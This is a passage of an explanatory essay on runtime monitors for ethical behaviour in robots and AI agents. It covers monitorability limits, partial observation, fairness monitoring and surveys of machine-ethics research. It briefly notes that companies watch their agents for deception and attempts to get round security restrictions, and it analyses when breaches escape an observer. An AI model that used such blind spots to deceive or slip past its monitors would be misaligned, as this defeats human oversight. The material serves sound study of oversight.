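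Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the test as a standard for autonomous systems. They object mainly to imitation, because a machine could pass by deception or with poor reasoning, and copying people could make it behave worse than it is capable of. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* reports their further objection that morality requires autonomy, so the test cannot verify morality in the strict sense. This objection matters less for monitoring, which judges actions and doesn't need the machine to be a full moral agent. The objection to imitation is more serious, because a monitor that imitates people will overlook the kinds of conflict they tend to overlook, and a moral Turing test would reward the mistake.

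As an alternative, Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification, in which designers make the system transparent and have it represent its norm-based decisions explicitly. This suits a program like the Pac-Man supervisor, whose rules anyone can read. Verification is much harder to apply to a language model, which contains no such list of norms. It checks only whether a system follows its norms, so people still have to judge whether the norms are good.

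When reasonable people disagree, testers can score the monitor against a range of acceptable answers. Suppose ten people consider the patient who refuses her medicine, and each marks every response they find acceptable.

| Robot's response | People who accept it | Correct verdict from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Try again later | 9 of 10 | Acceptable |
| Accept the refusal | 6 of 10 | Either |
| Try again at once | 2 of 10 | Unacceptable |

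In this scheme, the monitor makes an error if it flags a response that at least eight people accept, or approves one that at most two accept. If three to seven people accept the response, neither verdict counts as an error. The testers have to fix these limits before they see the monitor's verdicts, or they could widen the middle range until the monitor passed the test. They should also report how many cases fell in that range. If 70 of 100 did, even a perfect score would rest on the other 30.

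If the monitor gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, testers can also use cases where people disagree. When six of ten panel members find a response acceptable, a monitor that gives it a 60% chance of being acceptable matches the panel. One that gives 100% has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. This scoring favours monitors that give intermediate probabilities where people are divided, though it still treats the panel's opinions as the standard.

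### What a finite run can decide

A monitor cannot settle some questions even with perfect sensors and complete agreement about the rules. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a requirement monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, later events could still lead to a definite verdict. In the table, G means "always", F "eventually", U "until" and ¬ "not".

| Requirement | Form | Can a finite run show a breach? | Can it show that the agent met the requirement? | Monitorable |
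|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a drug without permission | G ¬x | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually tell the family about the fall | F y | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stay with the patient until a nurse arrives | p U r | Yes, if the robot leaves first | Yes, once the nurse arrives | Yes |
| Keep checking on the patient, again and again for ever | GF y | No | No | No |
| From some point on, always leave the patient undisturbed | FG y | No | No | No |

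A single unauthorised dose proves that the robot has breached the first requirement, but a year without one doesn't prove that it complies. One phone call to the family proves that the robot has met its duty to tell them. A year without a call doesn't prove a breach of that duty, because the robot could still call later.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the last two requirements, just as it cannot on the delivery robot's open-ended duty to call for help whenever a person falls. The robot might stop checking on the patient after a thousand visits, or resume after a month without one and never stop. Here too, setting a deadline, such as at least one visit an hour, would make the duty monitorable.

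A requirement can also become undecidable while the robot is running. Suppose the robot must either greet the patient at the next step or keep checking on the patient for ever. If it greets the patient, it has met the requirement. If it doesn't, it can meet the requirement only by checking for ever, and no later event can produce a verdict. Bollig uses the established term "ugly" for a record that can't lead to a verdict, however it continues. A well-designed monitor would report that it has reached this point, so that nobody keeps waiting for a verdict.

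Conflicts between open-ended duties are also impossible to prove from a finite record. If a robot must eventually visit two patients but can only be with one at a time, it can always put off one visit. The conflict can be proved only if both visits have deadlines and the robot cannot meet both.

These limits assume that the monitor has no information about what the agent can do. Such information can settle more questions. Suppose Rob's cabinet holds one dose and nobody can refill it. Once Rob has given that dose with permission, he has none left to give without it, so the monitor can confirm that he has met the requirement.

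### When the monitor sees only part of the run

Most monitors receive only some of the relevant facts, so even a simple breach can be undetectable. Bollig gives four small abstract systems in which an observer cannot see an error directly and has to infer it from other events. Each can be illustrated with a hospital where an auditor looks for doses that a robot gave without permission.

In the first hospital, the log records each dose but not whether anyone authorised it. Authorised and unauthorised doses leave the same record, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart. The hospital would have to record more information to distinguish them.

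In the second, every unauthorised dose triggers a stock warning the next day. The auditor still has no direct record of the missing permission but can infer it from the warning.

The third hospital also issues a warning after every unauthorised dose, but nobody can say how long the warning will take. The auditor will eventually learn of each dose, which would be acceptable for an annual review but useless for protecting the patient.

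In the fourth case, the log normally has an entry every minute, and an unauthorised dose leaves a gap. An auditor can detect the breach from the gap only if they know how many entries to expect. Someone who received the remaining entries without their times would miss it.

Observation can also be limited deliberately, because patients have a right to privacy. Bollig treats secrecy as the opposite of diagnosis. An event is secret if the observer can never infer that it happened, and an error is diagnosable if the observer always finds out eventually, so no event can be both secret and diagnosable for the same observer. A hospital that wants to detect every unauthorised dose and also keep all information about doses from its staff therefore needs to give the monitor and the staff different access. The monitor could read the full record and report only that a breach occurred, but the staff would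 still learn that somebody received a dose.

Designers can examine many of these limits before they build anything. If they have a finite-state model of the agent and a list of what the monitor will observe, an algorithm can determine whether the requirement is monitorable. Such a model is realistic for Rob's medicine cabinet, and the calculation could show that the cabinet needs another sensor. Nobody has anything comparable for a language model that converses freely, so testers have to rely on injected conflicts and samples of its ordinary conversations.

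## Why so few monitors have been built and tested

Hardly anyone has run tests like these, partly because there are few monitors to test. Davison and colleagues found few models for monitoring machine ethics when they wrote their 2019 proposal. In 2026, De Sanctis and colleagues wrote that most research on SLEEC rules still dealt with collecting, formalising and checking the rules, while implementation and testing "remain largely unexplored". They based this on an earlier survey of how developers build human values into software, not on their own count of monitors. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* lists the detection of emerging conflicts as an open question and proposes no concrete solution.

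Researchers have an incentive to describe their own topic as neglected, so surveys of the wider field are a useful check.

### What the surveys count

For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched eight databases, selected the relevant papers from 706 results and followed up related work. This gave them 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, including Winfield's robot and Arkin's governor. They report that over half the papers gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. In their classification table, however, the share is exactly half. Of its 50 entries, 11 have no evaluation and 14, including Arkin's governor, have an informal one.

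The survey has no category for monitoring. The closest category covers systems that judge a situation and leave the action to a person, which make up about 15% of the papers. One of these, SIROCCO, takes an engineering case that somebody has written in a structured language and returns relevant ethics codes and past cases, but it does not observe a running agent. Only 27% of the machines in the survey processed their input automatically. There is no time to encode each situation by hand while monitoring a running agent, so most of these machines would need a lot of work before they could be used as monitors.

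Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed agents that learn from rewards. Their search returned 605 results, and they kept 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their description of the selection. Only two papers used even moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. Many of the others used simple grids or games, including the vegan Pac-Man. Research teams rarely used the same test setting, and they generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics rather than with a rival method.

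*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey, suggests that evaluation is still patchy. Nearly half of the papers on methods that start from written principles had no evaluation, while most of those on methods that learn from examples had one. The survey was not meant to be exhaustive, so these shares describe only the papers it covers.

All three surveys count machines meant to behave ethically, not monitors, so they don't show how many monitors exist. They do show that the field from which monitors would come is small and that little testing has been done in it.

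### Too few agents to monitor

One explanation is that hardly any artificial moral agents are in use. Whether this is true depends on the definition. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that perhaps no current machine meets the stronger definitions, while the weaker ones risk crediting a machine with ethics when it cannot reflect or even act. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, asserts that systems with inherent moral reasoning already exist and proposes a framework for challenging their morality.

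Monitoring requires only the weaker kind of agent, such as a chatbot trained to follow a written constitution. Many people now use such chatbots, so a shortage of agents to monitor is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2019, although care robots that weigh explicit duties are still mostly research projects.

This explanation also shows why few monitors are in use better than why few have been tested, since a monitor can be tested without a deployed agent. Neufeld and colleagues, for example, tested their supervisor this way on thousands of games.

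### No agreed answers

Another explanation is that nobody can score a monitor's judgements without agreed answers to compare them with. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports no consensus on which ethical theory best suits any particular domain.

The difficulty is more serious for some requirements than for others. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers what law and safety rules demand, and soft ethics, which covers the choices that remain within those limits. For a drone that monitors the environment, airspace rules belong to hard ethics. How much the drone may disturb wildlife to get better data belongs to soft ethics, and reasonable people will disagree about it. It may be unclear when the drone has met a soft requirement, in which case a monitor has nothing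 definite to check.

There is some evidence that agreed answers to ethical questions encourage research. Zhong and colleagues note that medicine has attracted more work than most other domains, and suggest that its established principles of biomedical ethics may be the reason. The difference in evaluation rates is also consistent with this, since researchers whose system learns from labelled examples already have answers to score it against.

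But moral disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the public and experts largely agree on what counts as adequate moral behaviour in many everyday situations. Testers could start with those situations, or with cases where people recognise that duties conflict even if they disagree about the right response.

Some researchers have handled disagreement by leaving out difficult cases. According to Zhong and colleagues, ETHICS, the collection of moral questions used in the probe study, contains only scenarios with a clear answer. This makes a model's moral judgments easier to score, but it removes many of the cases most important for testing a conflict monitor.

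### Rare conflicts

Conflicts may also be too rare, or too hard to stage, to study properly. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe extremely difficult ethical decisions as exceedingly rare in ordinary life, and suggest keeping machines to mundane settings where such decisions don't arise. If designers followed this advice, a monitor would have even fewer conflicts to detect.

However, many ethical conflicts are not extreme dilemmas. Rob's conflict needed only a patient in pain and a broken wireless connection, both of which are common. The harder problem may be predicting such combinations. For example, the drone's flight path might be acceptable for months and then conflict with residents' privacy because of a new community event that testers hadn't thought to stage.

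Staging the conflicts that testers do think of is often cheap. Winfield's team needed only small robots and a virtual hole, and Zhang and colleagues had models write the requests. Zhong and colleagues also list ready-made tools, such as a framework by Akintunde and colleagues that generates test cases for an agent's ethical decisions and analyses the results. Another is *Ethical Smart Grid*, an open simulator in which agents representing households use and share electricity and have to consider whether everyone gets a fair share of comfort. Many of these resources are not yet popular, which suggests that a lack of test cases is not the main obstacle. But none of them replaces a trial in a real hospital or home, where staging a conflict is much more expensive and has to be safe for the people involved.

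### Who has access

Developers control access to the internal states of many agents, which is a barrier for outside researchers who want to study commercial language models. Access was much less of a problem in the other cases. The teams that built the hesitating robot and the rule-based supervisors had full access to their own systems, and the probe researchers used open models. Workload monitoring doesn't require access to internal states, yet its planned test remains unpublished.

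Academic publishing habits also make ethical machines hard to access. Most papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey specified the idea, but few gave details of the implementation, and even fewer provided the source code. A team that wanted to attach a monitor to somebody else's machine would often have to rebuild the machine first. De Sanctis and colleagues are an exception, as they published their source code.

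### Separate fields

The work is also scattered among robotics, formal verification, multi-agent systems and language-model research. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe machine ethics as several clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters. They identify one cluster that studies norms among software agents, one that translates ethical theories into logic, and one that uses machine learning. They base this description on how the field looked "at first glance" rather than on citation counts.

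Researchers also use varied terms for this subject. Vishwanath and colleagues had to search for eight terms, including "artificial morality" and "value alignment", to find papers on ethics and reinforcement learning.

The related-work section of De Sanctis and colleagues' paper illustrates the split. It covers tools for writing SLEEC rules and methods for building human values into software, but omits the Pac-Man supervisor, which, like De Sanctis and colleagues' own system, applies written norms to an agent while it runs. It does include a run-time monitor of values by Bennaceur and colleagues, but that system monitors people instead of software agents. It detects when people's decisions conflict with their own values, and was demonstrated with a shopping basket.

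These fields are not completely separate, though. Louise Dennis co-wrote both the formal verification of Winfield's consequence engine and the review of reinforcement learning that covers the Pac-Man work. Poor communication between fields is probably a better explanation for why research teams keep inventing their own tests than for why there are so few monitors, since any of these fields could have built some by itself.

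Zhong and colleagues suggest that evaluations may be missing mainly because nobody has implemented the ideas far enough to run them. Testing a monitor requires a running agent, or at least a recording of one. The four-level model, for example, specifies neither the agent nor the rules that each level would check, so it can't yet be tested.

### Monitoring under other names

The gap may also look larger than it is because researchers use other labels for similar work. Zhong and colleagues leave out fairness and cover multi-agent systems only briefly. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for terms such as "machine ethics" and "roboethics", which would miss a paper that described its subject as fairness or compliance with norms.

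Research under those labels is active. *A framework for monitoring agent-based normative systems* (Modgil, Faci and colleagues, 2009) describes monitors that use observers' reports to determine whether software agents have kept or broken each norm, and a working prototype built for electronic contracts. AI companies also monitor their own agents for misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to get round security restrictions.

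Fairness monitoring is perhaps closest to what Davison and colleagues were looking for. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors for systems that make decisions about people, such as a bank's lending software. The monitor observes a sequence of applications and decisions, without needing access to the software's internal model. After every event, it updates an estimate of how biased the system is, with a margin of error. The method assumes that the chance of each event depends only on the current state.

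One measure it can use is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get a loan:

gap = P(loan | group A) − P(loan | group B)

A simplified calculation shows how much data this takes. If the applications are independent and each group has n applicants, a cautious 95% margin of error from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, is

margin = 2 × √(ln 80 ÷ 2n)

| Applicants from each group | Margin of error for the gap |
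|---|---|
| 100 | ±30 percentage points |
| 1,000 | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±3.0 points |

If a bank approved 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the monitor would need data on roughly a thousand applicants from each group to show with confidence that the gap was real. The monitors run quickly, taking less than a millisecond to update after each event in experiments on simulated lending and college admissions.

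This is an ethical monitor by most standards. It has a precisely defined sign, a verdict with a known margin of error, and supporting experiments. But it covers only one kind of norm, equal treatment of groups. It can't determine whether the bank wronged a particular applicant, and it doesn't assess honesty or privacy.

The monitor also does not detect conflicts between duties. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B could repay it. If a bank lends to exactly those people, its lending rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points. To close that gap without turning away anyone who could repay, the bank would have to lend to 20 people in group B who could not, which might leave them in serious debt. Equal lending rates then conflict with responsible lending, but the monitor reports only the gap.

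The objection about labels is therefore largely right about monitoring for wrongdoing, at least where the wrong has a precise definition, but it is much weaker for ethical conflict. A monitor of norms or fairness can detect that an agent broke a rule, but usually not that the agent couldn't have followed all its rules.

### Should anyone build these agents?

Some philosophers think there should be no artificial moral agents to monitor. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject five reasons that researchers give for building them: to prevent harm, to earn public trust, to prevent immoral use, to get better moral reasoning than people's, and to understand human morality better. Engineers can often prevent harm, for example, by making a machine safer without giving it any capacity for moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and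 Robbins conclude that the burden of proof is on those who want to build such machines, and that commercial development should stop until somebody meets it.

If developers followed this advice, monitors that look for a conflict inside the agent would be of little use, because the agent would not represent its duties. Monitoring from outside would still matter, because an agent with no moral reasoning cannot recognise that anything is wrong. A hospital delivery robot of this kind can block a corridor during an emergency, and it is less likely than a moral agent to ask for help.

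Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objections to artificial moral agents also affect some monitors more than others. A monitor that only reports to a nurse leaves the moral decision with a person. But if a monitor blocks a robot's actions according to written norms, the two together closely resemble an artificial moral agent, and the objections would apply to them.

Formosa and Ryan (2021), in *Making moral machines*, reply that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They would prefer to ask which kinds are appropriate, in which settings and for what purposes, rather than accept or reject them all. In response to a related proposal that machines should not act autonomously where people disagree about the right action, Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that choosing to hold a machine back also has moral consequences. For example, if driverless cars could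 avoid many accidents, keeping them off the road would result in injuries that could have been prevented.

This reply shows that a ban is not automatically the safe option, but not that a car needs moral reasoning to avoid accidents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept a car with good brakes and reliable sensors. The passenger who needs the car to speed is a harder case for them, because a fixed speed limit rules out speeding in advance, whatever the passenger's need.
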